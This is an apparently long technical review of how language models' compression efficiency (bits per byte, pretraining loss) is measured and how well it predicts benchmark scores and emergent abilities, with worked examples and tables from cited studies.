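# How well compression efficiency forecasts emergent capabilities in language models

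## What compression efficiency is and why it might predict ability

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and a component called the tokenizer splits the text into them. Developers build a language model mainly through pretraining, in which they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (also called weights), the numbers inside it, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Engineers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential.

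A language model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits without losing a character, and its compression efficiency is how few bits it needs. The usual units are bits per byte and bits per character, which allow comparison between models with different tokenizers. Researchers measure it on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model can compress a memorised passage very well and still do badly on a new one.

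Compression efficiency interests forecasters because models that compress better tend to score higher on tests of ability. Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that the relation is roughly linear. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing one process, training a compressor on a very large corpus, and wants developers to compare their models by perplexity.

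### From prediction to code length

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that the best code for a known source spends −log₂ p bits on a message of probability p. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/4 costs two, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the cost of a text X with tokens x₁ to x_T is

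L(X) = Σ −log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls each term the surprisal of its token. The sum is the model's loss added up over the text, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the pretraining loss in bits. (Training software mostly uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

This example uses invented probabilities from two models for the text "The cat sat down", treated as four tokens. Uncompressed, the text's 16 characters occupy 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

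| Token | Stronger model: probability | Bits | Weaker model: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 | 1/16 | 4 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole text | 1/128 | 7 | 1/4,096 | 12 |

The stronger model needs 7 bits, or 0.44 bits per byte. Its loss is 1.75 bits per token, and its perplexity is about 3.4. The weaker model needs 12 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte. Its perplexity is 8, which means that each token takes, on average, as many bits to encode as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

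Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of 1/2, so the ideal code length for a token often includes a fraction of a bit, which can't be sent on its own. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in a fixed order, and gives each a stretch as wide as its probability. Suppose the text is "The cat sat down" and "The" gets the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75. The encoder keeps that stretch and divides it again according to the probabilities for the second token. "Cat" gets half of it, from 0.5625 to 0.6875. After "sat" the stretch runs from 0.625 to 0.640625, and after "down" from 0.625 to 0.6328125. Its width is now 1/128, the probability of the text, and seven binary digits, 1010000, are enough to identify it.

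The decoder runs the same model. It finds the first token, which is the one whose stretch contains the number, then feeds that token back into the model to get the next probabilities, and repeats this until the end of the text. The encoder and decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities. Mahoney argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that people predict text well but cannot compress it because no two readers agree exactly on the probabilities, and one reader's estimates drift over time.

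The stretches seldom line up so neatly with binary fractions, but the mismatch wastes at most 2 bits for a complete text, however long (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*). For practical purposes, the summed loss is therefore the size of the compressed file.

The reverse conversion, from a good compressor to a good predictor, is less reliable. Mazor and his co-authors prove that it works for compressors whose codes keep the texts in alphabetical order, as arithmetic codes do. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography rests), the conversion can fail badly for other compressors. Some compressor then encodes certain sources of text at the theoretical optimum, while every efficient predictor falls short by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text. This doesn't affect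 forecasters, because they start from a language model, which is already a predictor, and the conversion from predictor to compressor always works.

### The floor under the loss

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because a text is never fully determined by what came before. Write D for the true distribution of texts and M for the model's. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

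H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M).

H(D) is the entropy of the text, the bits needed even when the probabilities are exactly right. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss, the additional bits the model needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions match, and is the only part of the loss that training can reduce. Suppose that "The cat" continues with "sat" half the time and "slept" the other half. The entropy of that choice is 1 bit. A model that gives "sat" a probability of 1/4 and "slept" 3/4 needs 1.21 bits on average, so its excess loss is 0.21 bits.

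Nobody knows the true frequencies for real text, as we do in the invented case, so measuring loss gives only the total. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter. According to Mahoney, the results only narrowed it to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Mahoney's own simulations of the guessing game put it near 1, with about 0.25 more for capitals and punctuation. Calculation can't settle the matter either. One natural definition of the information in a text is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no algorithm can compute that length for every text. Mahoney gives the example of a file of a billion zero bytes, encrypted with the password "foobar". The file can be described in one line, but it looks like noise to anyone without the password.

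It seems unwise to treat the old estimates from guessing experiments as a limit that models are about to reach. Greene ran Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on English news articles from 2026, published about a year after the model's release, and measured 0.60 bits per byte. That is at the bottom of Shannon's range, even though the text included capitals and punctuation. The comparison is loose, since the sample was one megabyte and news stories repeat stock phrases.

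Not knowing the floor is a bigger problem for interpreting progress than for ranking models. The entropy is the same for any two models tested on the same text, so any difference in their expected losses comes entirely from divergence. But a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 bits per byte closes a tenth of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.10, and five sixths of it if the floor is 0.54.

### Language models as general compressors

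Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how far the equivalence holds in practice. They used existing language models with arithmetic coding to compress three one-gigabyte datasets: the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest model was Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained primarily on text. The compressed sizes, as percentages of the original, were as follows.

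| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech, but the ranking is the same with either set. The Wikipedia result is less informative because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The small model more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech, while Chinchilla compressed them better than formats designed for those kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's performance to in-context learning, a large model's ability to pick up the regularities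 of unfamiliar data from the stretch it has just processed, without any change to its parameters. These results are better evidence that compression tracks something general than any score on prose.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters occupy about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and when Delétang and colleagues count them as part of the output, the compressed Wikipedia file is about 14,000% of its original size. In Greene's results, Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model with 600 million parameters, reaches 0.80 bits per byte on the news sample if its weights are not counted and about 4,800 if they are. It would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text before its output, weights included, was smaller than that of zstd, an ordinary compression program.

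Counting the model's size stops a contestant from hiding the text inside the decompressor. The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds for compressing the same gigabyte of Wikipedia, counts both the decompressor and the compressed text. Its record is about 110 megabytes, according to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Mahoney mentions testing on unpublished data as an alternative. Hutter rejects it in the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a set of answers to common questions, because one can never be sure a secret test set has not leaked. A third method, prequential coding, has the encoder and decoder train identical models from scratch as the data arrives, so nobody has to send the weights. The compressed size is then the sum of the losses during training, which is the area under the loss curve.

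Forecasters mostly leave the weights out of the compressed size and measure compression on held-out text. That seems right for their purpose, since they want to know how well a model predicts new material and don't need to produce a compressed file. But this method is open to Hutter's objection, and test text that has leaked into the training data will make a model look better than it is.

### The thesis that compression amounts to intelligence

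The claim that good compression requires intelligence predates today's language models. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed the compression ratio on a standard text as a replacement for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. Suppose a machine can compute the probability P(s) that people would produce any string s. Given a question q, it can then compute the probability of each answer a as P(qa)/P(q) and reply with the same distribution of answers as a person. A perfect model of human text would therefore pass the test.

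In 2000 Hutter proved that an ideal agent acting in an unknown but computable environment should behave as if the shortest program consistent with its observations were generating them. Finding that program is a compression problem. The Hutter Prize FAQ illustrates the link between compression and prediction with a thousand digits of π, which look random. Only a reader who recognises them can compress the sequence or predict the next digit.

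The gap in the thesis is that it is about prediction, while most of what people mean by ability is about achieving goals. Its proponents acknowledge this. Hutter defines intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names two ingredients for a formal definition, compression and utility maximization (choosing the actions that lead to the best expected outcome). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, record the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily translate into a general-purpose artificial intelligence. The measure they prefer, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out at length, is

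Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent, μ ranges over all computable environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The formula adds up these expected rewards and uses compression only to weight them, with simpler environments counting more.

A model's predictions also don't change the text it is predicting, whereas an agent's actions change what happens next. Legg and Hutter criticize other tests with passive environments on this ground, saying that success in the real world takes more than an "insightful spectator", and the criticism applies equally to a compression test. A model could give high probability to a grandmaster's next move in printed games and still play badly once its own moves led to positions not found in any printed game.

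### From loss to abilities

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then post-train, chiefly through instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs for succeeding at a task). A downstream score is a model's result on a task or benchmark, not its loss on text. Published downstream scores usually come from post-trained models, while pretraining loss describes the base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's proposal, Mowshowitz (2026) objects for this reason that perplexity is "missing at least half the picture", but still considers it highly useful.

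Loss is attractive to forecasters because it changes regularly with scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss or score as a function of model size, amount of data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Someone who trains a series of small models can therefore estimate the loss of a far larger one before training it.

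Scores on particular tasks can behave differently. Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They infer that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2·10²² training operations, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design and about eight times as much training compute.

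The inference in the definition is open to question, because the absence of an ability from small models does not by itself show that nothing measurable in them could have predicted it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a continuing dispute over whether emergent abilities exist at all. Still, the average loss could easily miss the appearance of a new ability, since it covers every token in a large corpus and gives the digit that decides whether a sum is correct the same weight as a comma. Even if a forecaster knows a future model's loss to within a percent or so, the question remains whether a smooth, predictable loss makes the model's abilities predictable too.

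## Measuring compression so that models can be compared

To relate loss to ability, researchers need the losses of many models on one scale. Published losses are rarely comparable, because developers test on their own held-out text and count in their own tokens. A figure from OpenAI can be compared with one from Anthropic, for instance, only if both use the same text, amount of context and unit. Researchers therefore usually score models with public weights on the same text. They choose a corpus, check that no model trained on it, fix how much preceding text a model may use, add up the losses, divide by the size of the text in bytes, and estimate how much the result would change with a different sample. A careless choice at any of these steps can change which model scores best.

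### Choosing the text

A model that predicts one kind of text well may predict another badly. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) assembled *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 domains that include single Reddit forums, programming languages and branches of science, and trained six one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training corpus. The model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another, equivalent to losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The two sets overlap in content, but the second contains a lot of LaTeX, typesetting code common in scientific writing, and C4's filters had probably removed most text of that kind. The C4 model also got worse on 65 domains as training continued from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens.

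Those were small models with narrow training data, and recent models perform more evenly across types of text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scored 80 base models on 14 categories of text published in July 2026, grouped into five broad types. Across models, scores on any two types correlated at 0.80 to 0.97. Much of this agreement arises because some models are better at everything. After adjustment for each model's overall score, code and scientific papers still correlated at 0.84, but code and news did not correlate. For example, Google's Gemma-4-31B came first overall and compressed news to 0.60 bits per byte, against 0.66 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On mathematics papers, the Qwen model was ahead, with 0.46 against 0.48.

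An overall score therefore depends on how much weight each kind of text gets. Tan and colleagues weight their 14 categories equally, but ten are code or scientific papers, so their ranking favours models that do well on technical text. Some words within a text also affect the score more than others. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5% of a tokenizer's vocabulary, mainly the most common entries, accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

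It makes sense to measure compression on text close to the ability being forecast, and to report each kind of text separately. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* pairs general web pages with tests of knowledge, Python code from GitHub with tests of programming, and mathematics papers with tests of mathematics. The correlations between compression and test scores were weaker when the text did not match the test.

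### Keeping the text out of the training data

Developers can search their training data for the test text and remove it. For their six models, Magnusson and colleagues looked for paragraphs that exactly matched a test paragraph, ignoring very short ones, and discarded every training document that contained a match. This removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents, depending on the corpus. They did not do this for code, where short lines often recur by coincidence.

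Outsiders can't search a developer's training data, so they rely on text that is newer than the models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared older and newer text by compressing monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles from 2017 to 2023. The models they tested included Meta's LLaMA models, whose training data came mostly from 2020 or earlier. The results below are in bits per byte.

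| Model | Versions from 2017–2022 | Versions from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The larger model lost far more, presumably because it had memorised more. Contamination makes loss appear to fall faster with model size than it really does, which makes forecasting harder. Even the 2023 figures are probably too low, because updated articles keep much of their old text.

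A model's loss could also rise after its training data ends because newer text is harder to predict. The compression program gzip offers a rough check, as it has no training data. Li and colleagues found that gzip compressed the 2023 versions of Wikipedia articles slightly better than earlier ones, so the articles had not become harder to predict in any way that gzip could detect. It compressed BBC news from 2023 worse than earlier news, so harder text may explain some of the models' decline there. The models did not decline on scientific papers.

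Another test, called Min-K%, works on individual passages. It uses the tokens to which a model gives the lowest probabilities, typically the lowest fifth. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains some tokens with very low probabilities, so if even the lowest fifth have fairly high ones, the model was probably trained on the passage. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* applies the test to benchmark questions, but it could also be run on the compression corpus.

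Recently published text may still have appeared in a model's training data, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Developers' stated cutoff dates may be incomplete, and a new page may copy an old one. A public test set also becomes less reliable over time as new models train on it, even if their developers don't intend this. Anyone tracking progress over several years therefore has to collect new text each time and rescore the old models on it, because a 2024 score on 2024 text can't be compared directly with a 2026 score on 2026 text.

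### Context length and the sliding window

A model's loss falls as its context, the preceding text it can use for a prediction, grows. When Tan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on long scientific papers, its loss was 0.14 bits per byte lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a paper than between 1 and 2 kilobytes. Some designs gain less from a long context. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B is a recurrent model, which carries forward a state of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. Its loss was 0.005 bits per byte lower than Qwen3-8B's in the early stretch but 0.03 higher in the late one, so a test on short passages would rank the two models differently from a test on long ones.

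The context length should therefore be the same for every model and suit the tests that the loss will be compared with. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* sets it at 1,900 tokens, which was enough for every benchmark question in the study. A fixed number of tokens still covers more text under some tokenizers than under others. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting each document until it fits within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that every model reads the same passage.

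Most corpora contain documents longer than the model's context. The simplest solution is to cut them into separate chunks, but the first tokens of each chunk then have almost nothing before them, so their losses are high for a reason unrelated to the model's quality. A sliding window reduces this problem. For example, a window of 1,024 tokens can move forward 512 at a time. After the first window, each step scores only the 512 new tokens and uses the 512 before them as context. Every token counts once, and each token after the first window has at least 512 tokens before it.

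The same model can score quite differently on the same text depending on the method. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide to the calculation, gives GPT-2 large a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard Wikipedia test set with separate chunks and 16.44 with the sliding window just described. Li and colleagues found that a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens beat even separate chunks of 8,000, though it took about four times as much computation as separate chunks of 2,000. Mistral-7B compressed better than Qwen-7B under every method they tried with both, but comparing Qwen's result with a sliding window (0.604 bits per byte) to Mistral's on separate 2,000-token chunks (0.611) would wrongly suggest that Qwen compresses better.

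Separate chunks are acceptable if every model is evaluated on them, and Magnusson and colleagues use them because they take less compute. They also score each document alone, since joining documents from the same source would let a model use one document to predict another. Very short documents remain a problem under any method. In their data, collections of brief social media posts had higher perplexities than collections of long threads, mostly because of the difference in length.

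The measurement must also use the model's unaltered probabilities. Chat software often applies a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before picking a token. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured 2.87 bits per token for Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 3.17 at 0.7, a value that suits text generation. A noticeably lower loss at a temperature other than 1 would suggest a mistake in the set-up or poorly calibrated model probabilities.

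### Converting the loss to bits per byte

Tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a loss per token is an average over units of different sizes. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but there are fewer of them. To remove the difference, multiply the loss per token by the number of tokens, convert from nats to bits, and divide by the number of bytes in the text. In one step,

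bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.80 and its tokens average 3.6 bytes. B's loss per token is 11% lower, but A needs 0.90 / (0.693 × 4.5) = 0.289 bits per byte and B needs 0.80 / (0.693 × 3.6) = 0.321. B's compressed file is 11% larger because B has to predict a quarter more tokens for the same text.

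Li and colleagues scored three real models on English Wikipedia text from 2023, and ranking them by score per token gave the reverse of ranking them by score per byte.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens in the test text | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65,000 | 13.5 million | 2.695 | 0.665 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 126,000 | 12.8 million | 2.714 | 0.635 |
| Qwen-7B | 152,000 | 12.4 million | 2.751 | 0.622 |

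Taylor and McCoy keep perplexity as the unit but rescale it to what it would be if every model had used Llama 3's tokenizer. This ranks models the same way as bits per byte, because both methods divide each model's total loss by a number that is the same for all models. Before rescaling, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to beat Gemma 3 27B, with a perplexity of 4.10 against 4.74. Mixtral's tokenizer had split the text into 11% more tokens than Gemma's, and after rescaling Mixtral was slightly behind, at 4.99 against 4.90.

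Two mistakes are common. The first is leaving out the division by ln 2, which gives nats per byte instead of bits per byte. The result is 31% too low and makes a model look implausibly good next to published results. The second is taking the bytes per token from a different text. A tokenizer designed mainly for English may average more than four bytes per token on news and far fewer on code, so the average has to be measured on the test text itself.

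Bits per byte is still slightly unfair when models use different tokenizers. A model gives some probability to producing "raining" as one token and some to producing it as "rain" and "ing", but the score includes only the split that the tokenizer chose. According to earlier work that Magnusson and colleagues cite, this typically changes the result by less than 0.5%. They still prefer to train all models with one tokenizer where possible. For existing models with different tokenizers, it seems wise to treat a difference of less than 0.5% as a tie.

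Bits per byte also do not allow comparison between languages. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and up to four for other characters. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) compared translations of the same content in 1,155 languages. Burmese took 5.10 times as many bytes as English, and Georgian took 4.34 times as many. If a model needs 40 bits for a 100-byte English sentence and 40 bits for its 510-byte Burmese translation, it scores 0.40 and 0.08 bits per byte, although it has predicted the content equally well. This probably helps explain why, in *Uncheatable Eval*, Gemma-4-31B compresses encyclopedia articles in other languages better than English ones (0.49 against 0.56 bits per byte). Bits per character, the unit in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, are almost the same as bits per byte for English, but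 they also distort comparisons between languages, since a Chinese character carries much more content than a Latin letter.

### Sampling error

A model's loss varies somewhat from one sample of text to another of the same kind. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports that the correlation between loss and test scores strengthened as the sample of web text grew from 50,000 characters to about 3 million, then levelled off as it grew to 100 million. Three million characters is a few books' worth of text, so measuring compression takes little compute.

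A sample large enough to show a correlation across many models may still be too small to distinguish two models with close scores. The study drew three samples of 131 million characters, and a model's score varied between them with a standard deviation of about 0.002 bits per character. Several large models differed by no more than that. Llama-1-65B and Qwen-72B both scored 0.557, and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.559.

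Most of this variation affects all models alike, because a sample with more difficult documents raises every model's loss. For 16 of the 18 models, the average over the three samples was 0.001 or 0.002 higher than in the main run, and for the other two it was the same. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends on the error in the difference between two models' scores on the same documents, which is usually much smaller than the error in either score. If model A beats model B by an average of 0.010 bits per byte over 500 documents of similar length, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across documents, the standard error is 0.05/√500, or about 0.002. The lead is then more than four times its standard error. The calculation should use documents rather than tokens as its units, because the tokens within a document share a topic and a style, and treating them as independent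 would make the error look far too small.

Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 samples at each of several sizes from one corpus to see how much perplexity varied. They then took at least 100,000 tokens for most domains and a million for most sources. They point out that a few dozen books can fill a domain's token quota but are a poor sample of all books.

### Information Capacity

Bits per byte take no account of what a model costs to run. Yuan and colleagues propose a measure that does, which they call information capacity, and report it for 52 models on five datasets. It divides the saving from compression by the logarithm of the computation:

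IC = (C − L + b) / log₂ N.

C is the average size of a token's text in bits, L is the loss in bits per token, and N is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per token. The constant b, −24 for the mixed corpus, is a correction meant to give small and large models of the same series nearly the same value. For Qwen3-8B, the numerator C − L + b is 33.80 − 2.87 − 24 = 6.93, and dividing it by log₂ N, which is 33.8, gives 0.205.

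Yuan and his co-authors find that the tokenizer is the dominant factor, with a correlation above 0.98 between information capacity and the average text per token. This is because the saving C − L equals k(8 − r), where k is the average number of bytes per token and r is the number of bits the model needs per byte. When r is near 0.7, a 1% increase in k raises the saving about ten times as much as a 1% decrease in r. The bits per byte in the table are calculated from their figures for text size and loss.

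| Model | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte | Information capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.11 | 2.82 | 0.687 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.23 | 2.87 | 0.679 | 0.205 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.35 | 3.03 | 0.695 | 0.229 |

GLM-4-9B has the highest information capacity and the worst compression, though the comparison is slightly loose because each model was tested on 1,024 of its own tokens, and so on a slightly different length of text. Long tokens reduce the compute a model needs to process a given text, so a measure of efficiency can reasonably reward them. But a forecaster who used information capacity in place of bits per byte would mostly be ranking tokenizers.

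Information capacity is more useful within a model series, where the tokenizer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues assumed it was constant and estimated the loss of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model from that of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with an error of 0.5%. They had chosen b to make information capacity constant across models they had already tested, so this result is weaker evidence than a forecast made before the larger model existed.

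### Base models and post-trained models

All these comparisons use base models, because post-training shifts a model's probabilities towards text an assistant would write. This raises its loss on a corpus of news or code, most of which is a different kind of text.

Yuan and colleagues measured several models before and after post-training and found that compression worsened most in recent ones, which had been through more elaborate reinforcement learning. For Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, information capacity fell from 0.176 to 0.160. With the tokenizer and computation unchanged, that corresponds to a rise from about 0.63 to 0.78 bits per byte, slightly worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. It is implausible that post-training made Seed-OSS-36B less capable than a model a twentieth of its size. A post-trained model's loss on raw text reflects both what it learned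 in pretraining and how far post-training has moved it from ordinary prose, and the score alone does not separate the two.

The boundary between base and post-trained models is blurry because some developers mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data. This seems to matter little for compression. ByteDance released a second base version of Seed-OSS without such data, and its information capacity was practically identical (0.17633 against 0.17628). Some developers publish only the post-trained model, which is a bigger problem. Outsiders can't place OpenAI's gpt-oss or Microsoft's Phi-4 on the same scale because neither has a public base version.

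## Relating compression to test scores

After putting the losses of many models on one scale, a forecaster needs to find out how test scores change with loss. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al.) provides the broadest evidence. It tested 31 base models from nine developers on 12 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models are general-purpose, nine specialise in code and three in mathematics. The benchmarks cover knowledge, programming and mathematics, and the matching compression texts are the web pages, Python code and mathematics papers described earlier.

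### The linear fit

Averaged over all the benchmarks and all three texts, scores and bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, with fewer bits going with higher scores. A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. A model's score was typically 3.1 percentage points from the fitted line. These figures cover only general-purpose models, because specialised models took only the tests in their own field. Single benchmarks fitted nearly as well, which surprised Huang and colleagues, who had expected individual scores to be too noisy.

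| Benchmark | Content | Correlation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | −0.951 | 2.2 |
| Natural Questions | Questions typed into a search engine | −0.925 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | −0.913 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.890 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | −0.881 | 1.6 |
| *Knowledge average* | | −0.935 | 1.9 |
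| DS-1000 | Data-science code | −0.946 | 3.2 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | −0.916 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | −0.903 | 5.0 |
| *Code average* | | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| SAT-Math | College entrance questions | −0.933 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | −0.922 | 6.8 |
| MMLU-Math | The mathematics part of MMLU | −0.916 | 2.2 |
| MATH | Competition problems | −0.899 | 3.3 |
| *Mathematics average* | | −0.953 | 3.1 |

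On the knowledge tests, scores are about 1.4 points higher for each reduction of 0.01 bits per character. Falcon-7B, which compresses web pages worst at 0.649 bits per character, averages 47.9%, while Llama-2-70B, which compresses them best at 0.527, averages 63.1%. An error of about 2 points is small compared with that 15-point gap, and Huang and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change a score by as much.

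The line is better at predicting the general level of scores than at ranking similar models. If we fit it only to the twelve general-purpose models that compress web pages worst, it predicts an average of 62.2% for the other seven, which actually averaged 62.3%. Among those seven, the correlation between compression and score is only −0.39. For example, Mixtral 8x7B needs 6% more bits than Llama-2-70B to encode the same text but scores 0.1 points higher. Correlations generally weaken over a narrow range, and all seven models score between 83% and 85% on HellaSwag, so that test barely distinguishes them.

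### Where the line fits badly

Compression predicts test scores less well when the compressed text is unrelated to the test. For the 19 general-purpose models, knowledge scores have a correlation of about −0.83 with compression of Python code, compared with −0.94 for web pages. MMLU draws heavily on exams and textbooks, and its correlation with compression strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930 when Huang and colleagues replaced the web pages with a small collection of textbooks. When models solved GSM8K problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the results better than compression of either alone. A forecaster should choose the text before looking at the scores, because trying several texts and keeping the best will make the relation look stronger than it is.

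The format of a test's questions can matter even more. Huang and colleagues used an unusual version of MMLU, which shows the model only the question and scores the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The usual version also lists the options with letters, and there the correlation weakens to about −0.66. Falcon-7B and Yi-6B compress web pages almost equally well (0.649 and 0.638 bits per character) and score 41.9% and 45.8% on the unusual version, but they score 27.7% and 64.0% on the usual one, where guessing would get 25%. Huang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models on multiple-choice questions. It's also possible that Falcon-7B has learned many of the answers but can't reliably match them to letters.

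Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. The Min-K% test suggested that their training data included the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, and perhaps the test questions of MATH as well. The three models scored about 9, 12 and 15 points above the line that fits the other models, and including them weakens the correlation from −0.95 to about −0.89. The exclusion seems reasonable because the Min-K% result is a reason to distrust these scores apart from their poor fit. But forecasters want to predict the scores that developers will report, and some future models will have been trained on benchmark questions.

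The study also excluded models too weak to show the abilities it measured, since scores near chance are mostly noise. This makes it much less useful for forecasting emergence, because the fitted line only describes how scores improve once a model can already do part of a task. Scores stay at chance until pretraining loss falls below a certain level, called the loss threshold, and a line fitted only to capable models can't show where that threshold is. If every existing model is guessing, a forecaster has no slope to extend. Borrowing a slope from another benchmark doesn't help much, because the forecaster still doesn't know the loss at which scores will start to rise. The correlation of −0.93 is therefore evidence that existing abilities improve steadily, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted their first appearance.

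### Straight lines and curves

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested several newer code models on the same three Python benchmarks and found no clear linear relation between compression and scores. They suspected that the scores were unreliable. A base model may write a correct program in a form that the scoring software can't extract, or leave a placeholder where the code should be. Other models score unusually well because their pretraining data included instructions similar to the test questions.

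They therefore assembled a broader set of tests, in which models write, repair, explain and reason about code in several programming languages. They also gave each model a short additional round of training, called format annealing, to teach it the answer formats. This training uses 4,995 examples from public sources of code, rewritten in the style of the tests, and stops once no more than 1% of the model's answers on a standard coding test are empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to one.

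For compression, Xuyang and colleagues used code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The logarithm of the average score then had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. In symbols,

ln(score) = a − b × (bits per character),

so a given saving in bits multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. A straight line through the unlogged scores had an error of 0.115, against 0.057 for the logarithmic fit. The two errors may not be in the same units, since one concerns the score and the other its logarithm, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

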